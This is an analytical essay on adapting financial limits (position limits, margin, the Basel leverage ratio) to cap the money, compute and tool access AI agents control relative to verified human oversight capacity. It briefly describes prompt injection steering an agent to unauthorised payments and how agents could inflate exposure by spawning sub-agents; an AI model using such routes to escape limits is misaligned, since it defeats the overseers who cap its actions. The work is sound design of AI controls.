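# Margin, position limits and leverage ratios as models for limiting what AI agents control

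## What financial limits restrict and what AI agents control

Margin requirements, position limits and leverage ratios cap the financial risk a trader or bank may take on. Margin requirements base the cap on collateral already handed over, position limits on the size of a market, and leverage ratios on the capital a bank has to absorb losses, so the cap does not depend on the trader's own judgement. These rules exist because anyone who can borrow, or promise to pay later, can take on obligations far larger than they could ever meet.

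AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Companies now let agents buy things, start computing jobs and change records, and agents do this faster than people can check it. The question is whether the financial rules offer a workable way to limit agents, so that they control only as much money, computing power and access as the people and software overseeing them have proved able to handle.

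This became a practical matter in November 2026, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its Dots personal agents pay merchants. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent never has access to the card details and the user must pass a security check for every purchase. That is close to the tightest control possible, and it probably won't last. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that they should, since an agent that needs approval for each purchase is only a faster checkout. Once people approve an instruction rather than each purchase, one human decision can cover dozens of payments, and somebody has to decide how many payments to allow and how large they can be.

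Some programmers already let AI agents work without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, did this in roughly 20% of sessions in late 2025 and early 2026, while users with 750 sessions of experience did it in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (in about 9% of turns, against 5% for new users), so they had not simply stopped watching. Still, approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents already produce more than their users can meaningfully review.

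### Operators, exposure and oversight capacity

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Anthropic's broader definition includes any AI system with tools that let it act. The loop is what matters for setting limits, because it can turn one instruction into hundreds of actions that nobody listed beforehand.

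The **operator** is the company or person that runs an agent and is accountable for it. Reid and colleagues want every agent to have an identifiable, accountable party, and any limit on agents needs one too. Dismissal and liability can't constrain software that an operator can start and discard at will, so a rule has to bind the operator.

**Exposure** is the most that an agent or group of agents could commit or damage with the access it has. An agent that is allowed to spend $5,000 but spends only $40 has an exposure of $5,000, regardless of how likely it is to misspend the money.

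A cap on each action does not cap total exposure. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) notes that many actions by customer-service agents, each well below the ceiling, can add up to damage that no single action could cause. The paper also recommends monitoring the total across all agents that share an underlying model. An update from the model's supplier could change the behaviour of all these agents at once, so it would be a mistake to treat them as separate risks.

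**Oversight capacity** is the number of agent actions that reviewers can check properly in a period. The arithmetic is simple, and Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, sets it out for patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Let V be the number of items that need review, L the time one proper review takes, and C the reviewer time available. Review can work only if

V × L ≤ C.

When the checking time needed (V × L) exceeds the time available (C), the coverage ratio C ÷ (V × L) drops below one, and either some items go unchecked or every item gets a less thorough check. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but L is doubtful because nobody knows in advance how long a proper check takes or whether reviewers will keep to it when the queue is long. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly treats human attention as a limited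 resource to use on the actions that most need it.

In Naito's model, if the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito's institutions have to accept whatever the public submits, but an operator of AI agents decides how many agents run and what each may do, so it can reduce the review load (V) as well as raise capacity (C). Reid and colleagues suggest roughly this approach. They would set a maximum load per reviewer and, when the agents exceed it, slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This is already a limit on agents that depends on oversight, but it restricts the flow of work rather than the harm each piece of work could do.

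A reviewer can also clear a queue without reading it, so **verified oversight capacity** is oversight capacity multiplied by the share of planted errors that reviewers catch in tests.

### Money, compute and tools

What agents control falls into three kinds of resource, and only money comes with a natural unit.

**Money** here means payment authority: a wallet, a card token, the right to place orders on an account. An operator can add up dollars across agents, and the possible loss comes in the same unit as the limit. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) shows how far this goes. It describes a trading agent's authority with six numbers:

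- the largest order the agent may place
- the largest share that one position may take up
- the total size of its positions
- that total after opposite positions cancel out
- the most it may lose in a day
- the number of orders it may place in a given period

Even for a trading agent, though, numerical limits are not enough. The same paper also has to list what the agent may trade, and that list contains no amounts to add up. In its example, the agent may order shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple but no options or futures.

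**Compute** covers tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), processor hours, and the sub-agents that an agent starts for part of its work. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives each resource its own budget in its own unit. Its sample has 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside software, ten rounds of work and $5 of external cost, with web searches and processor seconds counted separately. It sets no exchange rate between these resources, and the agent has to stop when any one of them runs out. Sub-agents draw on the budget of the agent that started them, and the shares it hands out may not exceed what it has, so it can't enlarge its allowance by delegating.

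Because compute has a price, an agent's use of it can be capped in dollars. Such a cap works well for some harms but badly for those that have little to do with the bill. Ye and Tan repeat a second-hand story about two agents that got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. A dollar cap would have limited that loss. But a few dollars of tokens can pay for either a dull memo or a search for weaknesses in somebody's payment system.

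Agents can also use money to buy compute. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) describes a future in which OpenAI's coding agents buy extra model time and other services themselves, within limits that the user sets. An operator that capped such an agent's tokens but not its spending would have no effective token limit, because the agent could buy more.

**Tools** are the hardest to measure. They include credentials such as passwords and access keys, write access (the ability to change files and records rather than just read them), and the power to take irreversible actions. An operator learns very little by counting them, because a key to the meeting-room calendar counts the same as a key to the payroll.

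Anthropic's study attempts something like a unit of risk. Anthropic had its model Claude score tool calls for risk from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and trading cryptocurrency without supervision averaged 2.2. Such scores may be good enough to rank actions, but they can't be meaningfully added, because two cryptocurrency trades are not equivalent to one retrieval of medical records. The study also estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls, or about 8,000, were irreversible. That percentage does not distinguish a stray email to a customer from something much worse. Anthropic also could not always tell whether the actions were real or simulated.

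An operator can account for an agent's tools and credentials in two ways. It can restrict which tools the agent may use and how often, for example by allowing no more than 20 irreversible actions a day. Or it can estimate in dollars the worst damage each credential could allow and add that to the money the agent controls. The second method gives a single figure for exposure, but that figure is partly a guess.

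### The three financial rules

**Margin** is collateral against default. A futures contract commits two traders to buy and sell at a fixed price on a later date. A clearing house steps in between them, collects margin and bears the loss if one of them defaults. It takes initial margin in advance to cover the loss likely while it closes out a defaulter's position. As prices move, the losing side also pays variation margin, usually daily, so that losses don't accumulate. The clearing house compares the loss a position could plausibly cause over a short period with the collateral it holds, so a position in a more volatile market needs more collateral, even if it is no larger. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a limit that changes with the loss they seem likely to cause before somebody stops them.

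**Position limits** cap the position that one trader, or traders under common control, may hold in a contract. The regulator or exchange sets the cap as a fixed number, with the size of the market in mind, regardless of the trader's wealth or skill. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, describes a framework with three elements: the levels themselves, exemptions (for instance, for a business that is hedging, or offsetting a risk it already carries), and a policy on aggregation, which counts all accounts under common control as one. The law behind the limits targets speculation that causes "sudden or unreasonable fluctuations" in prices. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Derivatives* outlines the current federal limits, which apply to 25 commodity contracts that end in physical delivery. An operator could similarly set one fixed cap for all its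 agents combined.

**The leverage ratio** is a bank's capital divided by its total exposure, with no adjustment for how risky each asset is. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money, which takes losses before depositors do. Supervisors set a minimum ratio, so a bank that wants to grow past a certain point must first raise more capital. The ratio deliberately counts a government bond and a doubtful business loan of the same size equally. *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, from the Bank for International Settlements, describes it as a backstop that the Basel III reforms added after the global financial crisis. Other capital rules do adjust for risk, and the backstop guards against errors in those adjustments. Applied to agents, the ratio would be verified oversight capacity divided by exposure.

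### An example company

The three rules are easier to compare when applied to the same business. The business below is invented, with figures that keep the arithmetic easy.

A company runs 200 purchasing agents. Each may spend up to $5,000 a day, and spends all of it in ten purchases of $500. Four employees each review purchases for six hours a day, and each review takes six minutes. To test the employees, the company planted 50 errors among the purchases they reviewed, and they caught 40.

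| Quantity | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 200 agents × $5,000 | $1 million a day |
| Agent actions | 200 agents × 10 purchases | 2,000 a day |
| Oversight capacity | 4 reviewers × 6 hours × 10 reviews an hour | 240 actions a day |
| Coverage | 240 ÷ 2,000 | 12% |
| Share of planted errors caught | 40 ÷ 50 | 80% |
| Verified oversight capacity | 240 × 80% | 192 actions a day |

If the reviewers choose purchases at random and catch real errors as often as planted ones, a bad purchase has a 9.6% chance of being caught. They review $120,000 of the $1 million. Reviewing all of it at the same pace would take 34 people, who would still miss one error in five.

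Exposure and the number of actions can also change independently. If the agents bought the same goods in purchases of $50, exposure would stay at $1 million a day, so a rule based only on dollars would not reflect the change. But there would be 20,000 purchases to check, and coverage would fall to 1.2%.

The example assumes that the company's agents can only buy. Real purchasing agents might well have write access to supplier records too, in which case $1 million would understate what they could damage.

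## The case for fixed ceilings, as in position limits

The simplest rule for the company with 200 purchasing agents is to cap their combined spending at $1 million a day, regardless of test results, track record or risk models.

The argument for a fixed ceiling is that a limit based on estimated risk is only as good as the estimate. Estimates tend to be worst for new models, new tools and unfamiliar kinds of attack, which is when a limit matters most. The people best placed to estimate the risk work for the operator or the model's supplier, and both usually gain from a higher limit. An outsider can enforce a fixed ceiling by counting what an agent controls, without relying on those people's skill or honesty.

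A fixed ceiling also can't be raised by persuasion. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) describes prompt injection, in which malicious text steers an agent towards a payment that nobody authorised. Such an agent could pay repeatedly before anyone noticed. If the cap is enforced by the payment system rather than written in the agent's instructions, text that fools the agent doesn't change the cap.

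*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the appeal of fixed ceilings. The researchers gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. No agent could put more than 15% of its account into one market, borrow, or bring in money from another account, and the software refused any trade that the account could not cover. The limits did not make the agents better at trading, and over 57 days all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting money. But the researchers knew before the first trade that no agent could lose more than $10,000 on Kalshi, so they did not need to foresee these losses.

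### How the US limits work

US futures regulation has the most detailed version of fixed ceilings. A trader who holds certain futures contracts until they come due can demand delivery of the goods. If one trader holds contracts for more wheat than anyone can deliver, the sellers have to buy back their contracts at whatever price that trader names. This is called a squeeze, and the danger is greatest in the **spot month**, when the contract comes due.

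The CFTC's 2021 rule sets every spot-month limit at or below 25% of deliverable supply, the amount that sellers could realistically deliver. If sellers could deliver enough wheat for 40,000 contracts, no speculator could hold more than 10,000. Some limits also shrink as the last day of trading approaches. For light sweet crude oil, the ceiling drops from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 over the three business days before that day.

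In other months the federal limits cover only nine farm contracts, among them corn, soybeans and cotton, which have had limits for decades. These limits depend on open interest, the number of contracts outstanding. A trader may hold 10% of the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5% of the rest. With open interest of 200,000, the limit is

10% × 50,000 + 2.5% × 150,000 = 5,000 + 3,750 = 8,750 contracts.

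The permitted share therefore falls as a market grows, from 10% of a market with 50,000 contracts to about 4.4% of one with 200,000. Outside the spot month, the exchanges set either their own limits or "accountability levels" for the other 16 contracts under federal limits. Accountability levels are softer than limits, because a trader who reaches one has to give the exchange information about the position but only may have to stop adding to it or reduce it.

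Position limits rely partly on estimates of the market, but not of the trader. According to the rule's text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, exchanges provide estimates of deliverable supply, and the CFTC fixes each limit as a number in an appendix.

Position limits also change over time. In 2021 the CFTC raised them for eight of the nine farm contracts, partly because open interest had grown. If regulators recalculated a ceiling for AI agents from actual agent spending, it would likewise rise as spending grew, even if oversight of the agents had not improved.

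**Hedging exemptions** let a business go above the limit. A grain company with full silos loses money when prices fall, and it can offset the loss by selling futures. To qualify as a hedge, its position has to pass three tests:

- It stands in for a purchase or sale that the business has made, or will make, in the physical market.
- It is an economically appropriate way to reduce the price risks of running the business.
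- It arises from a possible change in the value of assets, liabilities or services that the business has or expects to have.

If the hedge is of a type on the CFTC's published list, the trader needs permission only from the exchange. For other hedges, the trader can apply through the exchange, and if the exchange agrees, the exemption takes effect unless the CFTC objects within ten business days. A trader with a sudden need can apply up to five business days after going over the limit. The 2021 rule did tighten exemptions for dealers, who can generally no longer claim one because a position helps them manage financial risk and have to show a link to physical goods.

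All this makes the ceiling less strict than it sounds. Still, a hedger gets the exemption because of something others can check, such as grain in a silo, not because someone predicts the trade will probably be fine.

Aggregation stops traders from getting around the ceiling by opening more accounts. Unless an exemption applies, traders must add together all positions whose trading they control and all positions in which they own 10% or more. CFTC policy also covers people who act together under an express or implied agreement. CME Group's *Position Limits* applies the same ownership and control tests to CME's own limits. Daly and Preiserowicz's *Recent CFTC Rule Changes* describes a later addition that also requires aggregation for "substantially identical" trading.

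The exception for natural gas shows how much the effective limit depends on how positions are counted. The spot-month limit is 2,000 contracts, but for contracts settled in cash, the CFTC applies it separately to each of three exchanges and to the off-exchange swaps market, so a trader can hold 8,000. The trader may also hold 2,000 contracts settled by physical delivery, which brings the real ceiling to 10,000. This leniency is odd because natural gas is the market in which the hedge fund Amaranth moved positions out of an exchange's reach in 2006.

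### Whether the limits prevent harm

The legal fight over US limits has lasted more than a decade. The CFTC's *Position Limits for Futures and Swaps* (2011) set limits on 28 commodity contracts. In September 2012, a federal court struck down nearly all of it in a case brought by a trade association for the swaps industry. The legal question was whether Congress had ordered the limits or required the CFTC to find them necessary first, so the ruling did not settle whether limits work.

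The CFTC did not finish a replacement until 2021. This time it found that the limits were necessary, because the contracts matter to the markets for the physical goods and those goods matter to the national economy. These are good reasons to think that a squeeze would do a lot of damage, but they don't show how much damage the limits have prevented.

British regulators have been more openly doubtful. The UK inherited EU rules that required position limits on all commodity derivatives. *Reforming the commodity derivatives regulatory framework* (2025), a policy statement from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), concludes that this breadth made markets less efficient, with "little evidence of the risk mitigation" that the rules were supposed to bring. Since 6 July 2026, the limits have covered only 14 critical contracts, such as copper, cocoa and Brent crude, plus closely related contracts.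 Trading venues now set the limits within a framework that the FCA supervises.

This weakens the case for a ceiling on everything an agent does more than the case for ceilings in a few dangerous places. The FCA kept limits where it thought disorderly trading would do the most harm, and extended them to a crude oil contract that had been exempt. Some of the complaints came from the firms that the limits restricted, and evidence of success is hard to collect because nobody can record the squeezes that limits prevented. Even so, the financial record supports fixed ceilings less strongly than their long history might suggest.

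### Ceilings that agents already face

Companies have started to put fixed limits on agents without waiting for regulators. What each limit can achieve depends largely on who enforces it.

A model provider can refuse to sell more tokens. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic capped each API customer's monthly spending, and raised the cap as the customer built up a payment record. This protects the provider against unpaid bills, but a customer's payment record is very weak evidence of how well it supervises its agents. OpenAI is much stricter about purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, where the user has to approve each one.

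Payment mandates attach the limit to the user's instruction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as Wagman describes it, uses cryptographically signed mandates to record what a user asked for and approved. The signature doesn't block a payment by itself, but a merchant or bank can check the payment against the mandate and refuse it. Wagman's main complaint is that a mandate can prove what the user authorised but not that the agent understood it. In her example, an agent with $5,000 to plan a family holiday books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. It stays within its budget, and every merchant delivers what it ordered. A spending cap can't prevent this failure, though it limits the loss to $5,000.

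Merchants can set limits at their own checkouts. In October 2026 Walmart announced Agent Profiles, due to launch the following month, which would let customers cap an agent's spending or require approval before it completes a purchase. Cross also reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab let outside agents read account data but not move customers' money, which amounts to a ceiling of zero. The payments processor FIS recommends the less drastic step of giving each agent a virtual card with a spending limit, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry date.

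| Who enforces the ceiling | What it can cap | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Tokens, and purchases through its own wallet | Agents that run on another company's model |
| Cloud company | Processor time and storage that it rents out | Payments, and computing on other clouds |
| Bank or card issuer | Money that leaves its accounts or cards | Other banks, and damage that involves no payment |
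| Merchant | Spending at its own checkout | Spending anywhere else |

For money, the bank or card issuer is in the best position, because every payment from an account must go through it. But none of these companies can add up everything one operator's agents do across several models, clouds, banks and shops. The operator can, but it is the party the limit is supposed to restrain.

Futures exchanges also cannot see what a trader holds at their competitors. The CFTC delayed exchange-set limits on swaps for that reason and chose to enforce the federal limits itself. No equivalent authority can see everything an AI agent controls.

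The UK has begun to give financial firms part of this job. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for banks, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what it may do and what its user has consented to. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders or that come from a wallet an agent controls. A regulated firm remains responsible for the AI it uses, even if another company built it, and has to show that it understands how autonomous the system is and can control its risks, including under stress.

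A company whose agents start to move money or arrange loans may need FCA authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). That could eventually give the FCA power also over model providers that now choose their own caps.

Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA suggests consumers either approve each transaction or let the agent act within predetermined limits. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) also reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits. The FCA appears to leave the size of those limits to firms and their customers, so its guidance does not amount to a position limit.

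Firms may also struggle to tell whose agent they are dealing with. The UK does not yet define an identity for agents, and the emerging private standards may not work with one another, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's account of a review for the FCA. Without a reliable link from each agent to its operator, a bank or regulator can cap individual agents but cannot add up what one operator's agents control.

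### Counting sub-agents

Aggregation matters more for agents than for traders, because an agent can start another agent in seconds. Suppose that each of the company's 200 purchasing agents starts five sub-agents, and each sub-agent gets its own limit of $5,000 a day. Exposure becomes

200 × (1 + 5) × $5,000 = $6 million a day.

The company's exposure has grown sixfold even though no agent has exceeded its limit. If the sub-agents also make ten purchases a day each, daily purchases rise from 2,000 to 12,000, and the reviewers' 240 reviews cover 2% of them instead of 12%. If each sub-agent then starts five more on the same terms, exposure reaches $31 million.

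The company could aggregate by family, so that each original agent and its sub-agents share one allowance of $5,000. This brings exposure back to $1 million and matches the budget rule Ye and Tan propose. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, builds a similar rule into the software that runs the agents. An agent can pass on its permissions to a sub-agent or narrow them, but never widen them, and a human's approval cannot make up for a permission the agent lacks. Zhang's main evaluation found no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals, out of 119 in each case. These results are encouraging, but the software controls only what passes through it. If an agent pays another company's agent to do part of the work, the software does not set the second agent's permissions.

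Family limits also don't stop the operator from starting more families. With 400 original agents, the company's exposure would be $2 million, even if every family kept to its $5,000 limit. Under the CFTC's control test, all the agents would share one ceiling of $1 million, however many the company ran, because the company controls them all. Under the ownership test, agents at a subsidiary or joint venture in which the company held at least 10% would also count toward that ceiling.

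"Substantially identical" trading is harder to translate to AI agents. Two unrelated companies that rent the same purchasing agent can share the risk from a supplier's update. Neither company controls the other, so a limit on operators would count their agents separately. A regulator that wanted to cap the combined exposure would probably have to set a ceiling for the supplier too.

### Differences in risk

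A fixed ceiling applies regardless of what the money is for. Buying $5,000 of printer paper from a regular supplier uses up as much of the allowance as sending $5,000 to a stranger. Models also differ in how often they misbehave, so a single ceiling will be too loose for the worst and needlessly tight for the best. Operators with reliable agents lose the work those agents could have done.

A fixed limit need not be uniform. The CFTC sets a separate limit for each of 25 contracts, and stricter limits for some of them as delivery approaches. It does not raise the limit for a particular speculator who seems safe. A company whose AI agents make purchases could similarly allow each agent $5,000 a day with approved suppliers, $500 with new ones and nothing for transfers that it can't reverse. Someone still has to judge which categories are riskier, but they do so in advance, when no urgent order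 is waiting.

Exemptions can deal with some of the remaining cases. Suppose a manager has ordered $40,000 of equipment and the invoice arrives. An agent that pays it would exceed its $5,000 limit, but the company already owes the money and anyone can check the invoice against the order. Hedging exemptions follow roughly the same logic. The FCA sensibly adds that venues should refuse the exemption if the trader could not unwind the position in an orderly way. A company could likewise refuse to exempt payments it could not recover.

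Even with categories and exemptions, a fixed ceiling will sometimes block a safe purchase. British experience suggests that these blocked purchases add up when limits apply to everything. A ceiling is easier to justify for irreversible payments or access to the payroll, where one mistaken risk estimate could cost far more than leaving a few agents idle.

Even with finer categories, the ceiling is not tied to the amount of oversight. If the company dismissed three of its four reviewers, the remaining one could check 60 purchases a day, and the share of purchases checked would fall from 12% to 3%, but the agents could still spend $1 million.

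## The case for a minimum ratio of oversight to exposure, as in bank leverage rules

A leverage ratio would limit a company's agents to some multiple of what its reviewers can properly check, rather than to a fixed ceiling of $1 million a day. A company that dismissed its reviewers would therefore also have to cut back its agents.

The company's four reviewers make 240 reviews a day and catch 80% of planted errors, although 50 planted errors are too few to pin that rate down. Each purchase is $500, so in dollars the company's verified oversight capacity is

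240 × 80% × $500 = $96,000 a day.

Its exposure is $1 million a day, so the ratio is 9.6%. Suppose the minimum were 20%. The agents could then control at most

$96,000 ÷ 20% = $480,000 a day,

which is enough for 96 agents at $5,000 each. The company would have to switch off 104 of its 200 agents, cut every agent's allowance to $2,400, or improve its oversight. Better reviewing alone would not be enough, because four reviewers who caught every error would only bring the ratio to 12%.

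| Reviewers | Share of planted errors caught | Verified capacity per day | Ratio with 200 agents | Agents allowed at a 20% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | $96,000 | 9.6% | 96 |
| 4 | 60% | $72,000 | 7.2% | 72 |
| 1 | 80% | $24,000 | 2.4% | 24 |
| 9 | 80% | $216,000 | 21.6% | 216 |

The main argument for this rule is that it makes growth depend on oversight, which is scarcer than agents. A company can start a hundred agents in an afternoon, but hiring and training a reviewer takes much longer. Each extra reviewer who performs as well as the first four lets the company run 24 more agents, so the people who want more agents also have a reason to want more oversight. Under a fixed ceiling, extra reviewers would add expense without allowing more agents.

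The ratio also suits companies of different sizes. A fixed ceiling of $1 million is far too loose for a company with one reviewer and needlessly tight for one with 400. Like a fixed ceiling, the ratio doesn't require anyone to predict how often the agents will go wrong.

This calculation is an illustration, not an existing rule. Its basic form comes from bank regulation, the comparison between review work and reviewer time comes from Naito, and the advice to test reviewers with planted errors comes from Reid and colleagues. The single ratio that combines them was invented for this example, as was the 20% minimum, which has no evidence behind it. Even at 20%, reviewers who picked purchases at random would miss four out of five bad ones.

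### How the Basel leverage ratio works

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors that writes international standards for national regulators to adopt. The Basel Committee's *Leverage ratio* sets this minimum:

Tier 1 capital ÷ total exposure ≥ 3%.

Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' money, plus some other instruments that can absorb losses. Total exposure covers the assets on the bank's balance sheet, derivatives, lending and borrowing against securities, and off-balance-sheet items such as promises to lend. Under a 3% minimum ratio, a bank with $3 billion of Tier 1 capital can have up to $100 billion of exposure. Banks generally calculate the ratio at the end of each quarter, which gives them a reason to reduce their exposure on that day.

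With a few exceptions, a bank can't reduce its exposure by counting collateral or guarantees, or by subtracting what it owes from what it owns. By the same logic, a company could not subtract insurance or expected refunds from what its agents control.

Banks whose failure could damage the global financial system need a leverage ratio above 3%. They already face a surcharge in their risk-based requirements, and the standard adds half of that surcharge to their leverage minimum. A bank with a 2% surcharge therefore needs a leverage ratio of 4%. If its ratio falls between 3% and 4%, it can keep operating but has to retain a share of its earnings, and that share rises as the ratio gets closer to 3%. A rule for AI agents could use a similar band, in which an operator may keep its current agents but not add any.

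Credit lines are the closest match to spending authority that an agent holds but has not used. When a bank grants a customer a $100 million credit line, it has promised to lend money but has not lent any yet. The Basel Committee counts 40% of most unused commitments as exposure, or $40 million in this case, and counts a guarantee of someone else's debt in full. If the bank can cancel the credit line at any time without notice, only 10% counts. The Committee tells supervisors to consider whether a bank could really use its right to cancel, and to raise the percentage if it could not.

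Consider an agent that may spend $5,000 but spends only $40. At the 40% rate its exposure would be

$40 + 40% × $4,960 = $2,024,

and at the 10% rate it would be $536. Counting the full $5,000 seems safer for agents. A bank's customers usually borrow for their own separate reasons, so they are unlikely to use all their credit lines on the same day. But 200 agents that run on one model could all respond to the same faulty update within minutes. The operator can withdraw their authority at any time, but this only helps if somebody notices before the money is gone.

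The Basel standard has a further exception that would fit agents well. National regulators may leave out certain business credit lines if the bank charges no fee for them, the customer has to apply for each withdrawal, and the bank decides only after checking the customer's creditworthiness at that moment. Such a line barely commits the bank to lend. An agent that needs a person's approval for every purchase is in much the same position, so an operator could reasonably leave that spending out of its exposure, as long as the person really checks each purchase.

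Counting unused authority would also encourage operators to remove permissions that nobody needs. If the company's agents rarely spent more than $2,000 a day, it could cut their allowances from $5,000 to $2,400 and keep all 200 agents, with little loss of useful work.

### Simple ratios and bank failures

The best-known defence of crude ratios, which treat every dollar alike, is *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials. A dog can catch a frisbee without any physics by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant. The speech argues that bank regulators should use similarly simple rules, because nobody knows the real probabilities of a financial crisis. A complex model based on a short history tends to fit noise and therefore predict badly.

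Bank regulation had grown more complex. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, was 30 pages long and had five risk weights. The third was 616 pages long, and a large bank's risk calculations could involve several million estimated numbers. Haldane and Madouros note that a typical model of loan losses used only 20 to 30 years of data, barely one crisis cycle.

They tested the two kinds of capital ratio on about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets each at the end of 2006. During the financial crisis, 37 of these banks failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the failed banks' leverage ratios averaged 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. The risk-weighted ratios, which were supposed to be more informative, did not differ significantly between the two groups.

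This argument probably applies even more strongly to AI agents than to banks. Companies replace their AI models far more often than banking has a crisis, so an estimate of an agent's risk may be based on a few months of experience with a model no longer in use.

However, the result reversed when Haldane and Madouros looked at about 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed. Among these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks may be simple enough for risk weights to work, or that the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because US banks already had to meet one and responded by buying riskier assets.

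The first explanation would favour risk weights for simple agents, such as those that reorder printer paper. The second is more worrying, because it implies that the ratio gives the best warning when nobody is trying to meet it. A further test by Haldane and Madouros supports simple rules even for small banks. When they fitted a model with five indicators to a sample of 100 banks, it predicted other banks' failures worse than each indicator did alone. With 1,000 banks, it still did worse than a single measure of liquidity. But that measure was not the leverage ratio, so the test supports simple rules in general rather than the leverage ratio in particular.

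They also thought the 3% minimum, which lets a bank hold assets worth about 33 times its capital, was too low. For the largest banks, they calculated that a ratio above 7% would have been needed to guard against failure in the crisis, while about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms. There is no comparable record of failures for AI agents, so a regulator that set the minimum at 5%, 20% or 50% would largely be guessing.

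### The shift into riskier activity

The main drawback of an unweighted ratio is that it makes risky assets relatively more attractive. A bank that has reached its limit can earn more by replacing government bonds with risky loans, without changing its ratio.

US regulators have worried about this since the 1980s. They introduced a leverage rule in 1981, later moved towards risk weights partly because of this concern, and introduced a stricter leverage rule after the financial crisis. *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) studies the effects of the stricter rule by comparing the 15 banks under it with the next 18 largest, using records of more than 75,000 securities.

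After regulators finalised the details in September 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the yield on the other banks' securities. Higher yields usually mean higher risk. The covered banks were buying riskier securities as well as selling safe ones, and they started more than three years before the rule took effect. Choi and colleagues found no similar shift in loans. Liberty Street Economics (2020), the New York Fed's research blog, suggests that buying different securities may be cheaper and more predictable than building relationships with new borrowers.

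Even so, the banks did not become riskier overall, apparently because those closest to the limit also raised their capital. Choi and colleagues conclude that the rule constrained leverage but did not seem to make banks safer.

European evidence is more favourable. Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, estimate that EU banks below the 3% minimum increased their risk-weighted assets by an extra 1.5 to 2.5% of total assets after the Basel Committee announced its plans. But they estimate that the benefit of more capital far outweighed the harm from this extra risk. In their simulations, the chance of distress fell even when banks took on three times the estimated extra risk.

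One reason is that banks still had to meet the risk-based rule, so a bank that exploited the leverage ratio by moving into risky assets would eventually reach the risk-based limit. Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena also argue in *Leverage ratio and risk-taking* that the two rules together should limit the shift, because a dollar of risky assets uses up more of the risk-based allowance than a dollar of safe ones.

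A company with AI agents would face the same temptation. If its agents had reached the 20% minimum, it would want to use each dollar of authority where it earned the most. It might place fewer routine orders with regular suppliers and pay more deposits to unfamiliar ones that offer a discount. Exposure would stay at $480,000, but the money would be harder to recover. The ratio would therefore work better alongside separate ceilings on payments to new suppliers and on irreversible payments.

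The US recently had to decide how tight such a ratio should be. Its post-crisis rule required a leverage ratio of 5% for the largest banking groups and 6% for their insured bank subsidiaries. This became the main constraint for some banks. According to Choi and colleagues, six of the 15 covered banks fell short of the coming leverage requirement at the end of 2013, while all of them exceeded the risk-based requirement by at least two percentage points.

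Regulators finalised a looser version of the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio in November 2025, and it took effect in April 2026. The largest banking groups now need a ratio of 3% plus half of one version of their risk-based surcharge, in line with the Basel approach. Their bank subsidiaries follow the same formula but never need more than 4%. *Final rule to modify the enhanced supplementary leverage ratio standards*, a memo by Federal Reserve staff (Aiken, Hewko and colleagues, 2025), estimated that capital requirements would fall by $13 billion, or less than 2%, for the groups and by about $219 billion for the subsidiaries. Nearly all of the subsidiaries' capital would still have to stay within the group.

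The regulators reasoned that a leverage ratio should be a backstop. When it is the tightest limit, it discourages banks from safe, low-profit business such as trading US government bonds. Miran (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, agreed and would have gone further by leaving government bonds and central bank reserves out of the calculation. The regulators declined, partly to keep the ratio independent of risk.

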